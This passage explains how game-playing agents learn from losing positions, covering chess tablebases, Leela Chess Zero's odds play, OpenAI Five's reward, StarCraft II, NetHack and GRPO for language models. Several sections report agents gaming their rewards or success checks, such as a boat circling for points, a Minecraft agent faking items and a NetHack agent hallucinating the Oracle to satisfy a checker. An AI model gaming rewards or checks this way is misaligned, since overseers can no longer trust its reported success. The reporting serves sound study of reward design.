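Chess has no winning margin, so a tie-breaker for the losing side usually uses the length of the game. Chess programmers have also left the reward unchanged and changed the opponent that the program expects to face, with more striking results. One such program now beats most of the grandmasters who challenge it at fast chess, even though it starts without its queen and they give up only a knight.

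### What endgame tablebases record

An endgame tablebase lists the exact result of every position with a certain set of pieces. A program builds one by working backwards from positions in which the game is already over. It marks every position from which one side can reach a win in one move, then every position in which all of the other side's moves lead to those wins, and repeats both steps until it finds no more. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces.

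The simplest endgame tables store only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. That is enough for a player who is winning or drawing and only has to avoid moves that change the result. Like the exact solution of Chomp, such a table gives a losing player no guidance. Jansen (1990) argued in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play* that because no move can turn a lost position into a draw or a win, the exclamation marks commentators give to excellent moves can only refer to the psychology of the game.

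Other tables also store a distance. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) defines distance to mate as the number of plies left if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. Distance to conversion counts the winner's moves until mate or a change in the pieces on the board, such as a capture. Either distance ranks slow losses above quick ones, as game length did in the opposition game.

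Judging moves only by results also limits what researchers can test. Haque and colleagues compared the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with tablebases. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. With 400 simulations per move, a strong version made 46 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions with a queen against a rook. The test left out lost positions, where no move could have counted as a mistake, so Leela's low error rate doesn't show how well it defends them.

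### A lost position with two defences

*Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) gives an example from a game between a program and an International Master. White has a king on e3 and a queen on c5. Black, the program, has a king on f5 and a rook on a6. Black is in check and has four legal moves.

| Black's move | Table of results only | Table with distance to conversion |
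|---|---|---|
| King to g6 | Loss | Loss in 19 moves |
| King to f6 | Loss | Loss in 18 moves |
| King to e6 or g4 | Loss | The queen attacks king and rook together and wins the rook |

A program using the first kind of table would be as likely to lose its rook at once as to hold out for 19 moves. With the second kind, it would play g6.

Delay can help Black in this endgame because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. There are no pawns, so Black can draw by keeping the rook for 50 moves. White never needs more than 31 with perfect play, but people waste many moves. A win-only reward that scores a draw above a loss would therefore favour a long defence against a fallible opponent.

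However, the longest defence doesn't always delay such an opponent the most. The next table shows how many replies Jansen lists as reasonable for White, by the length of the win each leaves.

| Length of White's win | Replies after king to g6 | Replies after king to f6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 moves | 0 | 1 |
| 19 moves | 5 | 3 |
| 20 moves | 4 | 5 |
| 21 moves | 6 | 4 |
| 22 moves | 3 | 5 |
| 23 moves or more | 3 | 2 |

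After the king goes to g6, White has five best replies, and each threatens to win quickly, so a person would probably consider them. After f6, the only best reply is a king move that threatens nothing. Jansen's program chose f6, which brought its loss one move closer, and the International Master answered with a queen move that wasted four moves. White was then 22 moves from winning, three more than if both sides had played their best moves.

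### Choosing moves against players who err

The program found f6 by predicting its opponent's mistakes. It considered moves that lost up to four moves sooner than the longest defence, and it looked two full moves ahead. For its own turns it used the value of the best move, and for its opponent's turns it averaged the values of the possible replies. The average gave more weight to moves people tend to favour, such as checks and attacks on a piece, and less to quiet waiting moves. By this estimate, White would be 22.7 moves from winning after f6 and 22.0 after g6.

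Jansen tested this approach on players from amateurs to the International Master, and on a chess computer. They played the side with the queen against programs that always chose a longest defence and against others that sometimes chose a shorter one to provoke errors. The figures below give the average distance the players lost per move. A player who loses one full move of distance per move gets no closer to winning.

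| Defence | Distance lost by the players | After subtracting distance the program gave up |
|---|---|---|
| First series: always longest | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| First series: up to 4 moves shorter | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Second series: always longest | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second series: up to 3 moves shorter | 1.28 | 0.99 |

The players made significantly larger errors against the programs that tried to provoke them, but those programs gave up about as much distance as they gained. A third version, which could give up only one move at a time, did better than the longest defence against two of the weaker players and slightly worse against the International Master, who had studied the endgame by then. Jansen concluded that he had found some evidence of a benefit, but not proof. He blamed the rough predictions, which combined a few rules of thumb using weights he chose by hand.

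Haworth (2003), in *Reference fallible endgame play*, replaced these rules with a single number for the opponent's skill, c. If a move leaves the win d moves away, the imagined opponent chooses it with a probability proportional to

d^(−c).

At c = 0, the opponent picks moves at random, and as c grows, its play approaches perfection. At c = 20, the opponent is about three times as likely to choose a particular move that leaves 18 moves as one that leaves 19. A program can estimate c during a game by starting with a range of values and, after each of the opponent's moves, raising the probability of the values that made that move likely.

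Under this model, f6 is the better defence only against opponents with c below about 2.7. For the replies in the table, the formula gives f6 an advantage of about 0.1 moves against a random player and a disadvantage of about 0.4 moves at c = 20. The model uses only distances, so it leaves out the human preference for checks and threats that Jansen's program was exploiting. The International Master's error fits Jansen's account, but one reply in one game is too little evidence to show which model predicts people better.

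A safer use of Haworth's method is to choose between defences of equal length. In 1978, Belle, a program with a distance table for queen against rook, defended that endgame twice against the grandmaster Walter Browne. Each game began 31 moves from a win. Belle drew the first under the fifty-move rule. Browne then studied the endgame and won the second by taking the rook on the 50th move.

Belle apparently chose at random among equally long defences. Haworth found four such choices in the second game, and in three of them Belle did not choose the move his model preferred. He estimated that better choices would have gained about a quarter of a move on average against a player of Browne's skill. The gain is small, but Browne had no moves to spare, and the better moves would have defended for just as long against perfect play. Haworth saw no reason for Belle to choose shorter defences deliberately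 against Browne, whose estimated c stayed above 17.

### Leela's moves-left output

Tablebases cover only positions with a few pieces left, so in a full game Leela has to estimate how long the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a network output, called moves-left, that makes this estimate. The developers mainly wanted to stop "shuffling", in which a program that is clearly winning moves its pieces back and forth without making progress, much like the delays in the opposition game.

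The search turns the prediction into a small bonus. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus favours shorter games when Leela is winning and longer ones when it is losing. The program works it out in three steps:

- It checks whether the value of the position, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above 0.80 or below −0.80. If not, there is no bonus.
- It multiplies the predicted change in game length by a slope and caps the result at 0.03.
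- It scales the bonus by how one-sided the position is. At a value of −1 the scaling factor is 1, so the full 0.03 can apply.

The list of settings gives the default slope as 0.00, presumably a small number rounded down. With a slope of 0.003, for example, a move that prolonged a lost game by five moves would earn 0.015, and one that prolonged it by ten or more would earn the full 0.03.

The threshold keeps the bonus out of close games, where it could do the most harm. In lost positions, the search may still sacrifice some winning probability for the bonus, as with other tie-breakers, but the amount is small. A bonus of 0.03 is worth 1.5 percentage points of winning probability if there are no draws. If, in the earlier example with three losing moves, the long defence (B) earns the full bonus and the trap (C) earns none, the search would choose B whenever the opponent had less than a 1.5%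 chance of missing the answer to C. Leela Chess Zero raised the cap to 0.1 for a championship match against the program Stockfish 14, which increases the possible sacrifice to 5 points.

The release notes include no measurements of how much the output reduced shuffling or whether it improved defence. They mention shortening wins as a use, but not prolonging losses. A separate setting that lets Leela use tablebases to finish games faster also applies only to winning moves. Even an accurate prediction of game length would have the weakness shown in Jansen's example, because the move that prolongs the game most under good play may be the easiest for the opponent to answer.

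### Contempt

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A program that starts without a knight or a queen would almost certainly lose against perfect play. According to Joshi, who later changed Leela's search for these games, even the best programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 at such odds before 2023.

Leela's first improvement came from a setting called contempt. For each position, the network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equal players. Contempt adjusts these predictions for a difference in strength, measured in Elo points. Like KataGo's handicap setting, it changes the assumed opponent but not the reward.

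The adjustment can change which move looks best because a weaker opponent is more likely to go wrong in some positions than in others. In an invented example, a quiet move gives Leela a 10% chance of a draw and otherwise loses, while a complicated one gives a 3% chance of a win and a 2% chance of a draw. Their values are −0.90 and −0.92, so the search chooses the quiet move. If contempt raises the chances to 14% for a draw after the quiet move, and to 12% for a win and 5% for a draw after the complicated one, the values become −0.86 and −0.71. The search then chooses the complicated move, which shows why a losing program with contempt plays complicated moves.

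Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* recommends searching at least 10,000 positions per move. Contempt changes the estimated results but not the network's initial move probabilities, which steer the search towards moves that are good against an equal opponent. A tricky but unsound move starts with a low probability, so a short search may never examine it enough to reveal its higher value under contempt.

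For a game at knight odds, the same post suggests setting Leela's playing strength to 2,700 and its advantage over the opponent to 250 points. It also advises raising the threshold for the moves-left bonus to 0.9 or 0.95 with extreme contempt settings. The first public programs for larger handicaps used higher values. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a strength of 3,300 and an advantage of 450 for these programs, which people play on the website Lichess.

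Contempt changed the opponent the network assumed it was facing, but did not correct errors in its evaluations. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were missing, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate some positions as if the bishops were still there, and so neglected weaknesses among its pawns. It had trained on normal games, in which players rarely have all their pawns and no bishops, and contempt could not make up for that lack of experience.

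### Networks trained on odds games

The developers therefore trained networks on odds games. They started from an existing Leela network and continued its training with games at knight odds (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). In these games, Leela with contempt played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, writes in a forum thread that the developers used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network, and that starting from scratch would have taken millions (Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*). Another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explains in the thread that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to play at odds as one colour and to expect human moves from the other.

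This gives the network experience of bad positions from which it can still win. A human-like opponent sometimes fails to punish an unsound attempt, and the resulting wins raise the value the network assigns to such positions and the initial probability it gives to the moves that lead to them. The search can then find tricky moves without first examining thousands of alternatives.

The new network gave grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman knight odds in 18 unofficial games. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Marcogio9 compares this with three earlier matches in which another program, Komodo Dragon, gave grandmasters the same odds and won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. The comparison suggests a large improvement, but the opponents and programs differed. Lenderman did not play Leela with contempt alone, so the match can't show how much the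 training added. Kaufman says the trained networks were much stronger than contempt alone, but he gives no figures.

### Searching without correcting the opponent

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that Leela played better at odds as it searched more positions, up to about 800 per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond those limits, its play began to resemble that of an ordinary strong program and became less effective.

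This happens because the longer a tree search runs, the more it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Suppose Leela considers a trap with one correct answer, and the search at first spends 60% of its visits on that answer and 40% on mistakes that let Leela win. The trap then looks worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2. As the search continues, it visits the correct answer almost exclusively, because that answer is best for the opponent, and the value falls towards −1. Every trap eventually looks as hopeless as a quiet defence. In the example of the three losing moves, a longer search pushes ε towards zero even though the real opponent hasn't improved.

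Joshi's method searches normally at each of the opponent's positions for a limited number of visits, then freezes the proportions. On later visits, it picks the opponent's moves at random in those proportions, so the trap's value in the example stays near −0.2 however long the search runs. On its own turns, Leela still searches for the best move. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

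| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with frozen opponent moves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

This is unusually direct evidence of why a losing program stops setting problems for its opponent, because only the treatment of the opponent's moves differed between the two columns. The reward was the same in both, and so was the number of positions searched in each row. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online.

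The method depends on the frozen proportions being roughly right. If the real opponent almost always finds the correct answer, Leela will overrate the trap. A very early freeze also leaves in mistakes that even weak players would avoid. Mcgowan says in the forum thread that the developers later reserved part of each search for the ordinary method, which prevents most of the resulting blunders. He says they also increased the share of frozen moves as the search continued, but that a long enough search still "refutes itself" and stops looking for tricks.

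Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) mentions a change that lets Leela examine more positions once its game is no longer objectively lost. This resembles the switch from patient play to playing for the win that SAI's developers proposed for Go. The post does not measure the effect of Leela's change separately.

### A queen for a knight

The largest recent test of Leela against strong players took place in March 2026, at a handicap of a queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The players had 3 minutes for the whole game, or slightly less with a few seconds added per move. Several International Masters and a grandmaster took part on the first day, and Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games.

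The organisers then allowed 3 minutes plus 1 second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, beat Leela overall, winning 20 to 14 after losing the first day. International Master Felix Xie had the next best score, with 25 points to Leela's 32. Two more players scored around 30%, and everyone else scored well below that.

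Leela often aimed for closed positions, in which its opponent could not make progress without giving back material. Opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to win, which is hard in three minutes. Leela resisted in this way although nothing in its reward directly favors resistance.

Other observers describe the same style. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela worsening its position by retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, and choosing pawn structures that people seldom meet. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, keeping the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if Leela must sacrifice more pawns to do so. An analyst who judged these moves by their exact value would call many of them errors.

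### Other handicaps, time limits and opponents

Training for one handicap carries over to similar ones. A single network, about a year old at the time of the Jerusalem event, handled knight, bishop and rook odds, and the queen-for-knight program used a network trained for rook odds. But Leela does much better without a queen than without two rooks, and the Jerusalem report suggests that a network trained for two-rook odds might change this.

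The opponent's thinking time matters more. At the Jerusalem event in November 2025, players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money for wins and draws, while Leela moved at blitz speed. The table compares its results at rook odds with those against leading grandmasters online, and also lists the other matches.

| Handicap | Opponents | Opponents' time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
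| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 83% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2,714 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Titled players, first 300 games | About 3 minutes | Over 86% |
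| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 41% |

The Jerusalem players did slightly better with 90 minutes than grandmasters rated almost 550 points higher did with three. Leela Chess Zero estimates the difference in Leela's performance between the two time controls at about 600 points, somewhat more than the usual gap of around 500 between blitz and slow chess. Much of Leela's success therefore depends on errors that people make in a hurry, but slow play did not eliminate them. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

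Nakamura's two results allow a rough comparison of handicaps against the same person. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. He also had the advantage of White in eight of the fourteen games at rook odds, but the hardware had improved since the earlier match, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the missing piece.

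Leela's settings model an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so Leela can also lose points against a weaker one. If the opening goes badly, its estimated score falls below 50%, and it rates a draw by repetition above playing on. For example, if it estimates 35% from playing on but would really score 70% against this opponent, accepting the repetition loses a fifth of a point on average.

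This happened in both events. In the queen-for-knight challenge, participants found draws fairly easy to get because Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted such draws while stronger ones played on, and Leela's performance rating was 2,417 against titled players and 2,321 against the whole field. The report attributes the difference to these draws. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings, which could also have lowered Leela's performance.

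Accepting a draw in a bad position is consistent with the reward, since a draw is worth more than a likely loss. The error is in the estimate of how likely the loss is. Leela has a setting that counts a draw as a loss for White, which would remove the incentive to repeat moves. But it would also make the program lose some games it could have saved, so estimating the opponent's strength more accurately would be a better fix.

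None of these results shows how Leela would defend against an opponent without human weaknesses. The retreats and sacrifices that work against people would probably fail against a program of similar strength, as the Lichess article says of the knight retreat. Experience also helps human opponents. Xiong said that many earlier fast games against the queen-odds program had prepared him for the challenge. A new challenge at two-knight odds opened on 21 March 2026. The organisers returned to 3 minutes with no added time because a player who had failed to win the first prize had just beaten the two-knight program convincingly with one extra second per move.

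## Dota 2, StarCraft II and NetHack: agents that lose every early game

Leela could learn from bad positions because it already played strong chess and its human-like opponent sometimes let it win. An agent that learns a long video game from scratch may have neither advantage. At first it acts more or less at random and loses every game, so, as described at the start, the reward doesn't show which losses came closer to a win. Designers have usually responded by rewarding progress during the game, and agents have often pursued it instead of winning.

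### When a batch contains no wins

Training programs commonly adjust an agent after each batch of games. Once the agent expects to lose, it learns nothing from a batch without a win, because every advantage is zero. If the agent wins a fraction p of its games, a batch of n games contains no wins with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures for batches of 100 games are below.

| Agent's win rate | Chance that a batch contains no wins |
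|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

At a win rate of 0.1%, only about one batch in ten contains a win to learn from. Even then, a single win doesn't show which of the agent's thousands of actions caused it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it remains after the agent starts winning.

### StarCraft II against the built-in opponents

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy everything the opponent has built. The game includes computer opponents at ten levels of difficulty. Pang, Liu and colleagues note in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) that an earlier DeepMind agent had not won a full game against the easiest of these opponents.

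Pang and colleagues simplified the task. Their agent played on a small map with two types of military unit, and it could perform common sequences of actions from expert replays as single moves. Every eight seconds, one network chose whether to manage the base or fight, and another network then acted every second. The agent trained in batches of 100 full games.

They compared three rewards:

- The win-loss reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.
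- The score reward used the points that the game itself awards.
- The handcrafted reward combined the final result and a penalty for time with rewards during play, such as for the number of workers, soldiers and supply buildings.

The win-loss reward worked about as well as the handcrafted one at low difficulty, but noticeably worse at level 7, the hardest level at which the opponent does not cheat. A lack of wins to learn from could explain this, since a beginner sometimes beats a weak opponent but almost never a strong one. However, Pang and colleagues don't report how often the agent with the win-loss reward lost at level 7, so it may have won some games. The version of the agent in this test also tended to miss hidden enemy buildings and settle for ties, so some of the gap may reflect trouble finishing off a beaten opponent.

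Training against easier opponents first also helped. An agent that trained at level 2 and then level 5 went on to improve at level 7, while one that started at level 7 made little progress. The easier opponents let the agent win some games without a change in the reward, as AlphaStar's matchmaking did. Combined with the handcrafted reward and a better combat model, this training produced an agent that won 93% of its games at level 7.

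The game's score gave the agent plenty of feedback, but a higher score did not always bring it closer to winning. At level 2, an agent trained on the score sometimes kept building it up and missed its best chance to attack the enemy base. In another version, Pang and colleagues based the rewards during play on parts of the score, such as the value of enemy units killed, and still rewarded the final result. That version did only slightly worse than their best one, so the score was more useful when combined with the final result than when used alone.

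### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. In a game of about 45 minutes, an agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months, mainly through self-play, before defeating the world champions in April 2019.

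Its designers wanted to maximize its chance of beating professionals, but they trained it on a detailed reward that they wrote at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. The table shows part of that reward. Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for every 10 minutes of play, which the last two columns reflect.

| Event | Who receives it | Listed reward | After 20 minutes | After 40 minutes |
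|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Whole team | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | Whole team | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Destroying an outer tower | Whole team | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Gaining 100 gold | One hero | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Dying | One hero | −1 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

Heroes become far more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster, so without the reduction, training would have concentrated on the late stages. The reduction also makes the result matter more as the game goes on. After 20 minutes, three barracks are worth more than the win, but after 40 minutes they are worth less than half as much.

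Killing an enemy hero carries a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience gained from the kill are rewarded separately, and together they would make kills too attractive. The team earns two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as the building loses health, so two lost games can earn different rewards even if the team destroys no buildings in either.

To adapt the reward to a contest between teams, the program also subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If one hero earns 0.6 for gold, each of the five enemies loses 0.12, so the changes sum to zero. When a team wins, each losing hero receives −5.

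The program then shares rewards among teammates according to a setting called team spirit, τ. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

With τ = 0.5, a hero who earns 0.6 while the others earn nothing keeps 0.36, and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, because only the team can win. They found that less sharing worked better early in training, when each hero was still learning basic skills and had to learn which rewards its own actions had caused.

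Berner and colleagues based the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply. For example, heroes keep the reward for gold even after they spend or lose it, so the added rewards do not cancel out over a game and can compete with the reward for winning.

### Training Dota agents on wins alone

In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained a version of their agent that was rewarded only for the final result. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on their rating scale, where random play scores 0, the hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of the time. This version needed much more experience than the same agent trained with the detailed reward.

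Self-play kept the reward signal from disappearing, because a beginner playing a copy of itself wins half of its games, however badly both sides play. If the agent had trained only against the hand-written program, it would probably have lost every early game. The Dota experiment is therefore mainly evidence about credit assignment, while the StarCraft II comparison at level 7 is closer to a case where the agent lacks wins to learn from.

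Discounting made credit assignment harder. A discount factor's time horizon is the length of one step divided by 1 − γ. At the start of a 45-minute game, the baseline horizon of three minutes makes a win at the end worth less than a millionth of its full value. The version trained on wins alone used a horizon of one hour, which raises this to about 47%. The detailed reward could work with a short horizon because rewards for towers, gold and kills arrive much sooner than the win.

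The version trained only on wins played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This is plausible for an agent rewarded only at the end, since late fights affect the result more directly than early choices.

The full agent's play from behind also changed during training. At first, it sought large group fights instead of building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an advantage, but it couldn't recover from falling behind. Its losses often lasted more than 45 minutes. When behind, later versions avoided fights and gathered resources.

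The reward could have encouraged both the long losses and the later caution. With a three-minute horizon, postponing a defeat by three minutes reduces its discounted penalty from 5 to about 1.8, and gathering gold earns a reward even in a lost game. But gathering resources is also sound defence if it lets a team fight back later. Berner and colleagues say only that the reward probably influenced the agent's style, and they did not compare how the two versions played when behind.

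OpenAI Five's matches against strong human teams can't settle the question either. Its five listed losses lasted between 36 and 52 minutes, while 16 of its 19 wins took less than 32. But nine of those wins ended early because the human team surrendered, which OpenAI Five never did.

### Human games as a guide

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, kept its reward for winning and used human games to find strategies that random exploration would probably miss. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players. During reinforcement learning, they gave it extra rewards for making buildings and units in the same order as in a sampled human game, and penalized it for straying too far from the imitation network's choices. Berner and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI Five, which left decisions such as buying items to hand-written rules.

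The extra rewards can differ between two lost games, because an agent can follow a human plan whether or not it wins. But they measure how closely the agent follows the plan, not how close it is to winning, so an agent that follows a plan unsuited to its opponent still earns them.

An agent trained on human data still needs a carefully designed reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes a Minecraft agent that OpenAI researchers first trained to imitate players in online videos, then rewarded for obtaining items on the way to harder goals. The agent found that it could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. It collected the reward but could not use the item to make anything else.

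An agent whose imitation training had focused on the first minutes of human games did not develop this habit. Its designers suggest that it had learned basic crafting well enough to reach more valuable items, which the fake items could never lead to.

### Points without progress

The same conflict arises when a game has its own scoring system. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

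Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the course. None of its reward depended on finishing, so it had no reason to leave the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) cites the case as an example of reward shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

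Dharna and colleagues also describe an experiment with small StarCraft II battles that had a similar result. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some units regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

Earlier agents in the same project, trained without such rewards, found a different shortcut. They moved their units outside the area the training program controlled, where StarCraft II's built-in AI took over and fought well enough to increase their reward. This time the agents were being rewarded for the outcome they had been asked to achieve, so the designers had to change the boundary. A win-only reward prevents an agent from gaining by collecting points instead of winning, but it doesn't control how the agent wins.

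### NetHack and its score

The lack of wins is an unusually severe problem in *NetHack*, a dungeon game first released in 1987. To win, or "ascend", the player must descend through about 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. According to Dharna and colleagues, ascension is so rare that an agent rewarded only for ascending has nothing to learn from. Self-play doesn't help, because the game has only one player. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when an agent kills monsters, collects gold and reaches new levels.

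*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition whose organisers ranked programs by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by average score. This is the strict ordering discussed earlier, but no program came close to ascending, so they all tied on ascensions and the score decided every place.

Many teams responded by maximizing the score at the expense of going deeper. Some kept their characters near the top of the dungeon, which protected weak ones from dangerous monsters. But characters found less food there, which probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. Other programs ended a game once they reached a certain score.

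Using the median strengthened this incentive. A program had to play many kinds of character, and an exceptional game with a strong one did little for its median. The winner's median was 5,300 points. About one in 20 of its games with the Valkyrie, a strong character, exceeded 30,000, but improving those games would not have changed its rank. A player needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, and people who ascend average almost 7 million.

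Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in this competition learned to stay on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, but in some of the best entries, people rather than a training algorithm were exploiting the score. The top three programs overall were hand-coded, and Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to upper levels intentional. RAPH, the best neural entry, also seems to have stayed mostly on the first level, but its designers trained only its fighting and wrote its exploration rules themselves.

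Hambro and colleagues note that the score generally rises with good play, although some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible. They suggest that future competitions reward specific achievements on the way to ascension. This would give agents partial credit for progress, but the designers would again have to decide which achievements matter.

### Rewards from language models

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that an agent might learn from many similar games what a player is normally supposed to do. Language models are another source of that knowledge, because their training text includes guides and discussions about games.

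*Motif* (2023) applied the idea to NetHack. A language model compared pairs of short messages from the game and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a second model to turn these choices into rewards, then trained an agent on those rewards. By changing the prompt, they also produced agents that preferred to collect gold, go deeper or kill monsters.

The method can't distinguish events that the messages don't describe. In one comparison, the language model's choices were an empty message and "It's solid stone," and its answer was that neither provided information about progress.

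Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that the Motif researchers gave the task of reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers then found that it was staying on the first level, killing a yellow mold and eating it. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so nearby monsters changed appearance at random. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

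This flaw was in the test for completing the task, not in the language model's reward. The researchers suspected that the agent found a loophole earlier agents had missed because the new reward had made it better at exploring. More frequent feedback can therefore solve the lack of successes and still expose an error in how success is defined.

Designers who use language models still have to choose what to reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a related NetHack system whose standard prompt tells the language model to prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. This reintroduces the measure that had led programs to neglect ascending.

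*MaestroMotif* (2024) uses a language model's feedback to train separate skills, and its results give some evidence against relying on NetHack's score. Agents trained to maximize the score performed poorly on a set of navigation and interaction tasks, as did an agent that imitated an expert. The comparison shows that a good score does not guarantee these skills, but it does not show that the new method would bring an agent closer to ascending.

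### What carries over to another game

The approaches differ in how much knowledge of a game they require and where it comes from.

| Approach | What people supplied | Evidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' StarCraft II reward | A choice of useful units and buildings, plus expert replays for the combined actions | The best agent won 43–74% of games against three stronger, cheating opponents it had not trained against |
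| OpenAI Five's reward | More than 20 weights and several hand-written systems, such as buying items | The reward needed only minor changes for new versions of Dota 2 |
| AlphaStar's human guidance | A large collection of human games | A new game would need its own collection |
| A game's built-in score | Nothing beyond the game's own rules | Many games have one, but it may not reflect the real aim |
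| Rewards from a language model | A prompt and text describing events in the game | New prompts produced different behaviour within NetHack |

Berner and colleagues expected their training methods to work in other contests between two teams, given enough simulated games. But the reward weights for barracks and gold are specific to Dota 2, so a designer would have to write new ones for StarCraft II and check again whether agents could collect the rewards without trying to win.

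A reward for novelty needs less knowledge of the game, but an agent can collect it without exploring. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent playing *Pokémon Red* received a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those it had already seen. It stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. Its designer fixed this by requiring a larger difference, and the right threshold depends on how much of the screen moves in a particular game.

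Language models may make it easier to adapt a reward, since a designer can rewrite a prompt instead of adjusting 20 weights. But the three language-model projects described here used NetHack, which players have documented in detail for decades. A better test would use the same method on a game released after the language model's training ended, and measure how often the agent wins as well as how much reward it collects.

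## Language models: training on groups of answers that are all wrong

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model writes an answer, the program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is usually win-only, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Self-play guaranteed the Dota 2 agents some early wins, but a mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the model is weak, so the model may fail every attempt at a hard question.

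### Scoring answers against each other

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

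Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the other seven. The wrong answers are therefore still tied even when the group contains a correct one, and a proof that fails in its last line gets the same −0.38 as a page of nonsense.

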